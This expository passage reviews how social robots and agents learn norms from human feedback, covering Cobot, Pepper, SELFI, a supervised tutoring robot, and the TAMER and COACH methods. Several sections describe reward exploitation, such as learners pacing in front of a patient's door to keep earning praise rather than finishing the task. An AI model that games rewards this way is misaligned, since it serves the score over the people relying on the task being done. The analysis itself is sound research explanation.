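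For a few people, though, Cobot learned a lot. The most active trainer, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times. Cobot learned to choose a roll call for User M with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 under a random policy. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but Cobot learned to choose comments on the mood of the room for User S with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random. When either of them came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted clearly towards what they had rewarded, and shifted back when they left.

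The separate policies limited how much User M could impose on other people. Suppose User M is in a room with nine users whose policies are random, and Cobot takes a plain average. It then chooses a roll call with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.22 \approx 0.30,$$

which is only slightly more than if User M were absent. With just one other person in the room, the probability would be about 0.61. If the designers had instead trained one policy on everyone's feedback, User M would have supplied nearly a fifth of it, and the other users would have had to sit through User M's roll calls even when User M was offline.

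A few policies also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated an old one. User C had strong preferences about what Cobot did while everyone was making roll calls one after another. User P used to follow Cobot to its room and train it there, and seemed to want different behaviour from it in private.

Isbell and colleagues judge the learning mainly by comparing the policies with the feedback that produced them. For Users M and S, the policies matched the feedback almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked with noisy feedback from real people, but weaker evidence that people liked the trained Cobot better than the random one, because the comparison includes no independent measure of their opinion of it.

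### Why the reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, whereas a reinforcement learner that is doing well normally collects more reward over time. The total amount of feedback, with rewards and punishments both counted as positive, also fell, so people weren't simply switching from praise to complaints.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later annoy them. For this reason, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, planned to keep adding actions. The other explanation is that users stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

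The second effect can hide successful learning. In an invented example, a user likes only roll calls and at first rewards half of them. A random policy starts a roll call on 22% of its turns, so its average reward is $0.22 \times 0.5 = 0.11$. Later, Cobot starts a roll call on 99% of its turns, more than four times as often, but the user now rewards only one in twenty. The average reward falls by more than half, to $0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.05$.

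Users M and S are the best evidence for this explanation. Both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they rewarded. But this doesn't show why they gave less, and they might just have been getting bored.

Cobot's policies for most of the other users were still close to random, so they can't have stopped giving feedback because it had learned their preferences. Many of them probably tried the commands a few times and lost interest. Falling feedback can accompany success, but a designer would need other evidence before treating it as a sign of success.

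### What silence means for a norm

This problem is worse for norms than for tastes, because we would expect silence when everyone is following a norm. A robot that has spent a week at the ice-cream stand without a reprimand may be complying with all the local norms. Or the customers may not care what it does, or may care but be afraid to speak up, as some passengers in the Cologne littering study were.

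Silence could also mean that a user had "gagged" Cobot. LambdaMOO users could do this to any character, and they then no longer saw any of its text. They had no reason to punish remarks they didn't see, so the people Cobot annoyed most may have contributed least to its training. A learner that only adds up rewards can't distinguish between these kinds of silence.

One way to tell compliance from indifference is to break the supposed norm and see whether anyone objects. Suppose people reprimand one violation in four when a norm is in force. The probability that they let $n$ violations pass without comment is then $0.75^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 11$. At the Cologne rate of about 14.6%, this takes 19 violations. A learner that wants to be fairly sure that people are indifferent has to commit about that many violations for each supposed norm, and if the norm is real, some of them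 will have left people worse off. The learner must also repeat the test from time to time.

Cobot did something like this without anyone planning it, because it chose its actions at random according to their probabilities. Even with User M, it occasionally did something other than a roll call, which gave User M a chance to react. Such a test does little harm when the "violation" is a remark about sports, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a nursing home still cares about its residents' privacy.

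### Individual taste or community norms

User M's apparent love of roll calls isn't a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense, because there is no sign that other people thought Cobot ought to make them, or that User M thought everyone else ought to.

User O's objection to repeated roll calls is closer to a social norm, since people in a chat room plausibly demand that others not repeat a joke too often. But Cobot stored the objection as a fact about User O, so it stopped affecting what Cobot did when User O left the room. Cobot could then go back to repeating itself in front of everyone else.

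Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, from that user alone, so nothing it learned from 200 people carried over to the next one. It started with a random policy for each newcomer to the Living Room, even if every regular had punished the same action. A person joining a community, by contrast, assumes that a rule several people have insisted on probably holds for strangers too.

A learner could combine a shared policy for what most people reward or punish with a small correction for each user. It would still have trouble telling a norm from a widely shared taste. In LambdaMOO, 5% of actions drew feedback, mostly from a few enthusiasts, so the learner would have had little evidence of what most people there wanted.

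### How the community reacted

Cobot encountered real norms in LambdaMOO, but its designers learned most of them for it. Isbell spent several months there as a user before introducing Cobot. He made friends, learned the etiquette, and suggested the idea of such a program to see how people would react. Isbell and colleagues write that the community's rules were largely unwritten, and that much of the work of introducing Cobot was learning them.

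They also tested the learning version with a few friendly users in a private room before releasing it in the Living Room. During this test they adjusted, among other things, how often it spoke unprompted, because users had little patience for "spam" (unwanted text), especially from programs.

Some users complained that Cobot had led to more spam, and others that it had changed how people interacted in the Living Room. Several raised questions about privacy, both jokingly and seriously. Cobot's statistics also had unplanned effects. Users competed to rank higher on its list of favourite playmates or to be the "most hugged", and some of the social consequences were so severe that the designers had to add controls.

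Several of these controls gave users some power over Cobot:

- They could opt out of its statistics, although it would still respond to them.
- They could gag it for themselves, using a command that worked on any character.
- They could silence it, which stopped it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time.
- A group of regulars, as well as Cobot's owners, could make it ignore a particular player who was using it to flood the room with text.

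Isbell and colleagues call these measures the minimum necessary. Most of them dealt with problems caused by Cobot's statistics and chatter, so we can't count them as complaints about the learning in particular. But they do show that "reward" and "punish" weren't enough for people to get the behaviour they wanted. A punishment made an action slightly less likely in future when the person who gave it was present. The silence command worked at once and for the whole room, which made it a much more useful form of disapproval for someone trying to have a conversation.

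### Why the mistakes were cheap

Nothing in the Cobot papers suggests that its exploration seriously harmed anyone. A mistake was usually just a line of text that somebody found irritating. If Cobot kept quiet on one turn in nine, it made about 56,000 unprompted remarks in five months. If ten people were present each time and each spent two seconds reading the remark, the reading took about 310 hours in total. But many of them enjoyed Cobot, and those who didn't could gag it.

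Cobot is a counterexample to a blanket rule against letting machines experiment in social settings. It is a much weaker counterexample to the argument Malle and colleagues make, because its mistakes were minor largely thanks to the list of nine actions. While exploring, Cobot could not deliberately insult someone or reveal a secret, because neither action was on the list. The designers had used their knowledge of the community to exclude such actions, which is a way of building in norms. Cobot therefore roughly fits Malle and colleagues' own recommendation.

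Limiting the actions in advance also limits what the machine can learn. The more unsafe actions its designers leave out, the fewer prohibitions it can discover. Cobot could learn that User O was tired of roll calls, but it couldn't learn through rewards to apologise, to console someone, or to leave two arguing people alone, because it had no such actions to try.

A short list of approved actions also doesn't rule out every serious mistake. The designers had approved starting a roll call, but they couldn't approve every sentence it might produce, because Cobot built its roll calls from whatever people had just been saying. If someone had mentioned that their father was in hospital, Cobot could have turned the remark into a word game.

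LambdaMOO's users were also unusually forgiving. They were technically skilled and curious about programs like Cobot, and the community had long had such programs, including an automated bartender. Many people already liked Cobot for its statistics before the learning began. Users would probably have been less patient with an unpopular program that started making remarks every few minutes, and they might have given it even less feedback.

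The designers also had the advantage that Cobot could only produce text. It's harder to list harmless actions for a robot that moves among people, because even approaching someone can frighten them or block their way.

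## Robots that learned among passers-by and schoolchildren

Researchers have also let physical robots learn social behaviour in cafés, offices and schools, and they have limited the harm in quite different ways.

### A greeting robot in public places

Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to learn when to greet people. They used Pepper, a humanoid made by the company Aldebaran, and put it in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and common rooms. Like Cobot, it could only choose from a short list of actions:

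- wait, while moving its head at random;
- look towards a person, by turning to a sound or movement and following whoever was there with its head;
- wave and say "Hello" or "Hi";
- offer a handshake, by holding out its right hand for a few seconds.

The robot's reward came from a touch sensor under a woollen glove on its right hand. Offering a handshake earned 1 if someone touched the hand and −0.1 if nobody did. The other three actions always earned 0.

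The robot can still learn to value a wave, because a wave may lead to a handshake. In an invented example, someone accepts a handshake with probability 0.1 if the robot offers it immediately, and 0.6 if the robot waves first. Offering immediately is worth $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = 0.01$. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Qureshi and colleagues used, waving first is worth $0.99 \times (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-0.1)) \approx 0.55$.

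Pepper spent about four hours a day among people for 14 days and took 13,938 steps, or about one every 14 seconds. It updated its neural network afterwards, in its resting position, because Qureshi and colleagues considered any pause in front of people unacceptable. They then recorded new scenes and showed three volunteers what the trained robot would do in each. By majority vote, the volunteers judged 95.3% of its choices right. For example, it waited when someone was working on a laptop, carrying things or walking away.

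This is good evidence that the robot learned to read situations, but weaker evidence that it learned good manners. The volunteers saw the robot's choice before they judged it, and more than one choice could count as right. They were also watching recordings, so the robot never interrupted their own work. Qureshi and colleagues report no measure of what the passers-by thought.

### What a wrong greeting cost

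Most of Pepper's mistakes were probably just awkward. In one, it held out its hand to someone trying to take its picture.

The robot must have made many such mistakes. Qureshi and colleagues set it to choose entirely at random at first and to reduce the share of random choices steadily to 10% over 28,000 steps, but it took only about half that many steps. On this schedule, about 55% of its choices were still random on the last day, and about 78% over the whole experiment. If a quarter of the random choices were handshakes, it offered its hand at random about 2,700 times, though sometimes nobody was there.

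The handshake was also the only action in which the robot could grip a person. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), a later paper from the same group, describes the gesture. The robot holds out its arm for three seconds, and if the sensor detects a touch, it closes its hand on the object that caused it ("hopefully the person's hand"), though a sleeve or bag strap would earn the same reward.

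Disturbing passers-by in other ways did not affect the reward. If the robot said "Hello" to a student who was trying to concentrate, it received a reward of 0, the same as if it had waited. It left people with laptops alone because they were unlikely to shake its hand. If they had been too polite to refuse, it would have learned to interrupt them. A handshake earned the same reward whether the person was reluctant or delighted.

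The designers also decided how pushy the robot would be. Ignoring later rewards, suppose a person accepts a handshake with probability $h$ and a refusal costs $c$. Offering is better than doing nothing if

$$h - c(1-h) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad h > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of $c = 0.1$ for a refusal, the robot should offer its hand to anyone with more than a 9% chance of accepting. With $c = 1$, the chance must be above 50%. Qureshi and colleagues trained five versions with penalties between 0 and 1 and saw this pattern. The robot always tried to shake hands when there was no penalty and was reluctant to when the penalty was 1. The version with a penalty of 0.1 best matched the volunteers' judgements, so people's opinions did influence the final behaviour, but through the designers' choice of penalty.

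### A navigation robot that practised on recordings first

Pepper started with random behaviour, but the robot in *SELFI* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2024) could already find its way around a building. It used a short period of live learning to improve how it behaved near pedestrians.

They first trained the robot's policy on 80 hours of recorded robot navigation, which included more than 4,000 encounters with people. Then they let it drive around and learn, with an estimate of value that had two parts:

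$$Q(s,\tau) = J(s,\tau) + \bar{Q}(s,a)$$

Here $\tau$ is the robot's plan for its next eight moves and $a$ is the first of them. $J$ scores the plan with the same objective as in pretraining, which rewards progress and penalises collisions and intrusions on pedestrians. $\bar{Q}$ is a correction that the robot learns live. Because the correction starts close to zero, the robot at first drives much as it did after pretraining, and it explores by randomly varying its movements. It therefore doesn't have to learn from scratch not to drive into people.

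During live learning, the robot earned reward for moving towards its goal. It lost 0.3 for a collision, 0.3 for driving over uneven ground, and 0.1 whenever the nearest pedestrian was less than half a metre away. It detected these events with a bumper, a motion sensor and a camera.

Hirose and colleagues trained it in three parts of one building: an entrance with a café, an office entrance, and a loop of narrow corridors. In each, they stopped after 15 laps or two hours. People had to intervene gradually less often during training, and almost never by the fifteenth lap. With the other methods they tried, interventions became more frequent over the first few laps before falling.

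They then compared the trained robot with robots trained in other ways over five laps in each place. The table gives averages per lap for SELFI and two alternatives. One continued live training with only the pretraining objective. The other, residual reinforcement learning, added a learned correction directly to the movements of an existing controller.

| Training method | Collisions with pedestrians | Seconds too close to pedestrians | Human interventions |
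|---|---|---|---|
| SELFI | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.27 |
| Pretraining objective only | 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.73 |
| Residual reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 28.7 | 2.07 |

These figures compare finished policies, so they don't show how much any one robot improved between its first lap and its last. The fall in interventions is the evidence for that. The pedestrians in this comparison were also participants who walked agreed paths and slowed or stopped if the robot got in their way. In a separate test, people moved around the robot more freely, without knowing which method was controlling it. They rated SELFI better overall than the alternatives and found its movements less intrusive.

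Even so, at 0.2 collisions per lap, the trained SELFI robot bumped into pedestrians about three times in 15 laps. That may be tolerable for a small, slow robot in an office, but hardly for a heavy one in a nursing home.

### What the two hours leave out

Two hours of live learning in each place is little compared with Pepper's 56 hours. But Hirose and colleagues also had to decide how much weight to give the learned correction, and they say nobody can predict the right balance without some trial and error on real robots. While searching for good settings, they collected another 50 hours of experience in the café area alone, so people there were around a learning robot for far longer than two hours. The search may not have to be repeated everywhere, since a weight that worked in one place also worked in the others.

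The main safeguards were the pretraining and the people who could take over the controls. These people did not always watch or follow the robot during live training, because Hirose and colleagues wanted pedestrians to behave naturally. Closer supervision would have made the training safer but less like everyday use. The researchers consulted their institution's human-subjects committee, which determined that the study did not count as human-subjects research under US federal regulations. The consent requirements in those regulations therefore did not apply to the pedestrians, even though the robot was learning from encounters with them.

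The robot also had no way to learn what these pedestrians minded. Hirose and colleagues set the distance to keep at half a metre, and the robot learned how to keep it while getting to its goal. If a person glared at the robot for passing at 60 centimetres, the reward did not change. The designers built in this norm, as Malle and colleagues recommend. Hirose and colleagues suggest that evaluations from people during live learning could lead to better behaviour.

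Others have avoided live learning. *SocNavGym* (2023) introduces a simulator for social navigation on the grounds that reinforcement learning needs too much data and offers too few safety guarantees for the real world. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) has a simulated robot practise against a model of a pedestrian, to prevent the "sidewalk salsa" in which two people who meet keep stepping to the same side. The robot trains without a pedestrian for the first thousand episodes and with a stationary one for the next thousand, after which the pedestrian walks and reacts. The work is an early proof of concept. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, restrict a learning robot's movements to fixed bounds and test the method in extensive simulations and on a real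 robot.

Live learning still has its supporters. Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025), in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, aim for general-purpose navigation models that keep improving from what a robot experiences on the job. (Stachowicz and Levine also worked on SELFI.)

### A tutoring robot that proposed its actions first

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, also thought that a robot has to learn among people, because simulators don't reproduce human behaviour well enough. But they wanted the robot to behave acceptably from the first minute, so they let a person stop any action before the robot carried it out.

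They worked with children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, keeping animals alive by moving them towards things they could eat. A small humanoid robot called NAO sat across from the child. It could encourage or congratulate the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something on the screen, or move an animal as a hint. If we count each combination of animals and objects separately, the robot had 655 actions, far more than Pepper or Cobot.

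A supervisor sat out of the child's view with a tablet that showed the game. The learning went as follows:

1. Twice a second, the robot's program registered the situation as 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something.
2. The program compared the situation with stored examples. Each example consisted of an action, the relevant part of the situation, and a reward of 1 or −1. If the closest examples suggested that an action would be appropriate, the program proposed it on the tablet.
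3. The supervisor could accept the proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposal after a short delay.
4. The program stored an accepted action with a reward of 1 and a cancelled one with −1, and used these examples for its next proposals.

The program began with no examples, so at first the supervisor had to choose the robot's actions herself. When she did, she also marked what had prompted her choice. For example, if she moved the mouse towards the wheat, she could mark those two items, and the program would then ignore the wolf and the eagle when it looked for similar situations. This helped it learn quickly despite the 210 numbers.

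### How the robot did on its own

Senft and colleagues compared three groups of 25 children. One group had a passive robot that only gave the initial instructions. The second had the supervised robot, which kept learning from one child to the next. The third had an autonomous robot that used the policy learned with the second group, and nobody approved its actions. The supervised learning took a little over three hours in total.

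The autonomous robot behaved much like the supervised one. It used only actions that the supervisor had demonstrated, though it used some more or less often than she had. It also timed them similarly, relative to when the child had last fed an animal. Children with either of these robots discovered more correct pairs of animals and food during the game than children with the passive robot, and there was no significant difference between the supervised and autonomous groups.

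However, Senft and colleagues found no meaningful effect of the robot's behaviour on how much the children learned about food webs. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means that a child gained all the knowledge they had been missing, the average was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised robot and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The researchers also acknowledge that a hand-written or even random policy might have worked as well as the learned one.

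The experiment showed that a robot can learn one person's way of tutoring in a few hours, but the test scores give little reason to think that this way of tutoring was effective.

### What approval in advance buys

The 2019 argument assumed that someone has to violate a prohibition before a machine can learn it. This isn't necessary when a supervisor approves the robot's actions in advance. If the robot proposes to congratulate a child whose bird has just been eaten, the supervisor can cancel the proposal, and the robot receives its penalty without the child hearing the remark.

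It also helps with rare reprimands, because a supervisor has the job of objecting. The robot in the earlier calculation needed 4,800 violations to collect three reprimands for each of 400 prohibitions. With a supervisor who catches every bad proposal, it would need 1,200 cancelled proposals and no violations. If she misses one in twenty, the expected number of violations is

$$400 \times 3 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 63.$$

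This is optimistic for a system like Senft and colleagues', which treats a proposal as acceptable if the supervisor does nothing. A proposal the supervisor misses reaches the child, and the robot may also learn to repeat it. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, note that people who teach robots tend to give less feedback as learning goes on, because they get bored or tired. The tutoring robot would count that missing feedback as approval.

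Senft and colleagues could have required the supervisor to confirm every action explicitly. The robot would then have stayed idle whenever her attention lapsed, which is much safer with children, but she would have had even more to do.

### What it costs

The numbers of proposals the supervisor accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant across the 25 children, although Senft and colleagues had expected her work to decrease as the robot's proposals improved. She did report that the work felt easier with practice.

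In a published extract from the session with the 23rd child, the robot made eight proposals in the first minute of play. The supervisor confirmed two, told the robot to wait after four, and replaced two with actions of her own. One replacement was to move the mouse towards the wheat, and the child fed the mouse a few seconds later. The supervisor took between about one and six seconds to respond to each proposal, a delay that matters when the robot proposes praising something the child has just done.

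According to her diary, the robot proposed actions too often for her to consider each one properly. Early on, she cancelled everything to be safe. After many sessions, she wrote that she still tended not to let the robot act on its suggestions "even when they are valid". If she wrongly lets an action through, the child may react badly and she can correct the robot next time. Wrongly cancelling a good action is harder to discover because nobody finds out how the child would have responded, and the robot stores a penalty for the action.

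What the robot learns also depends on what the supervisor notices and believes. She could see the game on her tablet, but she might miss that a child was embarrassed by the robot's encouragement, or overestimate how much children like praise. The robot would then learn her mistake. She was a psychology PhD student who did not know the study's hypotheses, and she later became one of its authors. A different supervisor might have taught a different policy. Because only one person trained this robot, we can't tell from the experiment how much of what it learned was a norm that other adults in the school would recognise.

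Finally, a person can approve actions in advance only if there is time. There would have been enough with Pepper, which acted about once every 14 seconds. An assistant with a tablet could have cancelled the handshake offers to people with their hands full, but would have had to stay for 56 hours. SELFI's robot chose a movement three times a second, or 21,600 times in two hours. Nobody can approve that many movements one at a time, so a person has to watch and take over when something goes wrong, or the designers have to write rules that block bad movements automatically.

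## People teaching a simulated care robot

A simulated robot can wait while its supervisor thinks, and no patient suffers if she misses a bad proposal. Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University used a simulated robot to study how people teach norms when they can choose their method.

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could either instruct it or evaluate an action it proposed. Teaching systems have typically accepted only one of these methods, but 89.5% of the participants used both. They switched between them depending on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done, and how much it seemed to have learned. Chi and Malle (2023) add in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that the choice also varies with people's emerging trust in the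 robot.

A teacher's choice of method is informative. A teacher who stops giving instructions and starts evaluating probably thinks the robot has understood the basics. A learner that accepts only scores can't detect this switch, and it also can't use the instructions.

### The game behind the experiments

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) had outlined this way of teaching three years earlier, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. They propose that researchers first ask a community about its norms and program the answers into the robot. People from that community then correct the robot in a "Norm Learning Game". The teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and that a nurse has asked it to take Ms. Jones her medication. The robot proposes what to do, and the teacher responds.

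The robot can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different correction:

- It may mistake the context, and the teacher tells it that this isn't the patient's room.
- It may lack a norm, and the teacher adds one, such as asking the chief physician before picking up pain medication.
- It may know the right norms but rank them wrongly, and the teacher says that announcing itself matters more than going straight in.

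A frown would look the same in all three cases, which is a good reason to let people use words.

As with the tutoring robot, the teacher can reject a violation before it happens, which answers part of the 2019 argument against trial and error. The first version of the game needs only text, so it avoids much of the work of building a realistic virtual hospital.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues also measured how much norms overlap between contexts. They showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library and a beach, and asked what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, they took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions, which gave 80 of each. Of the prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions. The 80 prohibitions included a little over 50 different ones.

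This overlap reduces the earlier estimate, in which a robot had to learn 8 prohibitions in each of 50 contexts. With the same overlap, the robot would have to learn about 260 prohibitions instead of 400, and probably fewer, since 50 contexts offer more chances for overlap than eight contexts do. If the robot needs three corrections for each prohibition, a teacher has to reject about 780 proposals, which takes a little over two hours at ten seconds each.

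### Working out the reward from the teaching

Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner for people who teach by both instruction and evaluation. They represent the norms of a context as a reward function. The robot uses what the teacher says and does to estimate which reward function she has in mind, then plans with that estimate, whereas Cobot collected rewards from the people teaching it.

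Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, give the details in a companion report. The robot describes each place by features, such as the type of room, and keeps a weight for each feature. Together, the weights $w$ determine the estimated reward. From this estimate, the robot calculates the value $Q$ of each action and turns the values into probabilities:

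$$\pi(a \mid s; w) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a;w)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b;w)}}$$

The better an action looks, the likelier the robot is to take it. The teacher then responds, either with an instruction $a_f$ (the action the robot should take) or with a score $f$ for the action $a$ it took. Put together, the robot adjusts its weights to increase

$$\sum_{\text{instructions}} \log \pi(a_f \mid s; w) \;+\; \sum_{\text{scores}} f \,\log \pi(a \mid s; w).$$

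The first sum is large if a robot with these weights would have done what the teacher told it to do. The second grows when the robot becomes more likely to repeat actions with positive scores and less likely to repeat those with negative ones. Hsiung and colleagues call it a "pseudo-loss" and use it to find the direction in which to change the weights. It isn't strictly a likelihood, because a negative score could push it up without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

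In an invented example, the robot is at a junction where it can take a shortcut through a treatment room, which it values at 2, or go around by the corridor, which it values at 1. It goes around with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^2) \approx 0.27$. The teacher tells it to go around. If the robot lowered its weight for treatment rooms by 3, the shortcut would be worth −1, and the probability of going around would rise to 0.88. Since the lower weight makes the teacher's instruction much more probable, the robot shifts its weights in that direction.

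This one correction affects every treatment room in the building, whereas ordinary Q-learning would have changed the value of one action at one junction. But if the teacher objected only because a patient was undressed, the robot will also avoid empty treatment rooms unless it has a feature for whether a patient is undressed.

### Results in a grid world

Hsiung and colleagues tested the learner on a 5-by-10 grid of squares in five colours. The robot had to reach a goal of one colour and avoid prohibited colours. Its teachers were computer programs with different habits. The researchers repeated each test 50 times.

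One teaching program scored each move by comparing its long-term consequences with those of the robot's usual behavior. A robot that gave much weight to later rewards reached the goal but committed many violations, while a short-sighted one committed few violations but rarely reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attributed these failures to the robot treating each score as applying to its latest move, when the teacher was scoring long-term consequences.

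Another program scored only the latest move, assuming that the robot would behave perfectly afterwards, and took off extra points for an immediate violation. Both its short-sighted and far-sighted robots committed few violations, and the far-sighted ones also reached the goal.

The researchers then combined this scoring with instructions. More instruction tended to reduce violations and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal, but the proportions made only a modest difference. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% scores seemed the best compromise. Rosen and colleagues also sped up learning by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable, so they didn't have to comment on individual steps.

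These results show that the learner can use both kinds of teaching when the teacher is consistent. They are weaker evidence about human teachers, because the teaching programs knew the right answer and chose between instruction and scoring at random, whereas Chi and Malle's participants chose according to what the robot had just done. Hsiung and colleagues hope that people's systematic choices will make them better teachers than the programs, but these simulations can't confirm that.

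### Why praise should not be added up

Using the teacher's scores directly as the robot's reward would be simpler than estimating a reward function, but it can go badly wrong, even with a sensible teacher.

Suppose a robot has to carry medication down a corridor to a patient's room, four steps away. The teacher gives it +1 for every step towards the room and −0.5 for every step back. Her scores leave no doubt about which way it should go. But if the robot takes one step back and one step forward, it earns

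$$-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$$

and is where it started. It can do this as often as it likes. Entering the room earns 1 and ends the task, so a robot that adds up its scores has good reason not to go in.

Discounting later rewards doesn't necessarily help. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot at the patient's door can earn 1 by entering. If it keeps stepping back and forward instead, it can expect

$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.1.$$

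The best policy is therefore to walk straight to the door and pace up and down in front of it. Going in is better only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.82.

The teacher could stop the pacing by scoring a step back at −1, or by praising the robot only when it delivers the medication, though it would then get no help along the way. She would also have to notice that the robot was pacing to earn her praise, since it might look confused about the route.

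Malle, Rosen and colleagues avoid a related problem in their plan for a norm-competent robot. If the robot were rewarded for every prohibition it obeyed, it could collect endless reward just for not crashing into objects. They would penalize violations and give no reward for mere compliance.

### What people mean by praise

Whether pacing is a practical problem depends on how people teach. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with virtual dogs. Each dog had to follow a path to a house on a nine-tile grid and stay out of a garden. People who see rewards as a way to motivate the dog should avoid scores that give it a net reward for walking in circles, while people who use rewards to say "that's right" have no reason to worry about this.

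In the first experiment, people saw 24 dogs make one move each and chose a response to each move: a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise or a few treats. They also said which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would like better than being left alone. Of the 39 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 36 rewarded at least one circular walk that, judging by their own answers, a dog would find worthwhile. One such walk, through the garden and back to the start, earned an average total of 1.20, while a single move could earn at most 1.

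People might behave differently when they can see the dog learn. In another experiment, 41 people taught a single dog that was programmed to improve regardless of what they did. They gradually gave it smaller rewards, but after it had performed perfectly for a week of "game days", correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 on average. The long walk through the garden no longer earned significantly more than zero, so the change in people's scores went some way towards removing that circle.

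The strongest evidence comes from three experiments with 180 people each, in which the learners really did respond to the scores. Some were ordinary reinforcement learners that tried to collect as much reward as possible. Others treated the scores as evidence about which policy $\pi^*$ the teacher had in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the lesson, and $f_i$ is the teacher's score for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. In one version, the learner started by treating 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. It then favoured policies that would explain the teacher's scores, much as the Brown learner favours reward functions that would explain the teaching.

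People taught these learners the whole task. The reward-collecting learners also learned to stay on the path, but they often walked back and forth on it and never entered the house. The problem was the scores people gave, since Ho and colleagues had checked with simulated teachers that all the learners could be taught within the time available. There was no sign that people reduced the rewards for intermediate steps when a learner exploited those rewards, even though they had been told that their bonus depended on the dog's performance. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet.

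I expect people to behave much the same way with a care robot, although training a virtual dog for ten short rounds is different from working with a robot for months.

 

The participants also meant different things by their scores. In the first experiment, 15 people clearly scored each move as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, although most of them had written beforehand that the dog should get to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. A learner that treats every reward as a sign of a correct move would misinterpret their scores.

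Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, earlier found that people use rewards to communicate several things. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. People could send a positive or negative score at any time, and could click on an object to attach the score to it. The instructions described the scores as feedback, but many people used them to point out what Sophie should pick up next. Fifteen of the 18 at least once rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, when there was nothing yet to praise.

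Most people also gave more rewards than punishments, even at the start, when Sophie was doing badly. Some may have wanted to encourage her. Whereas Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, Sophie's teachers gave more during the first three quarters of the lesson. Many said they did so because the feedback seemed to be helping. Thomaz and Breazeal responded by adding a separate signal for guidance, and by having Sophie look at the objects she was considering, so that people could see when she needed help.

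### TAMER: judging the present action

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the pacing problem by not adding up scores over time. It learns to predict the score $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that a person would give to each action, and picks the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

In the corridor, the robot predicts a score of +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it steps forward every time, including through the patient's door. Choosing the action with the highest predicted score is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0 and treating the scores as reward.

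The robot then relies on the teacher to look ahead, because TAMER doesn't work out later consequences. If a detour now would save a patient trouble later, the teacher has to praise the detour. TAMER also doesn't solve the problem of the 16 people who rewarded steps in both directions. When forward and backward steps have equal scores, the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same score whenever the robot takes it. Later work casts doubt on this. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that when people watched a series of good, average or bad policies, their feedback depended on what they had seen before. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that people gave the dog smaller rewards as it improved.

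Suppose a care robot used to barge into patients' rooms. The first time it stops outside, the delighted teacher gives it a score of 0.6. Later it learns to knock, but after a few weeks she gives knocking only 0.4 because she has come to expect it. TAMER now predicts a higher score for standing silently outside the door than for knocking.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

COACH, introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), builds this change into its interpretation of feedback. It treats a score as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does:

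$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

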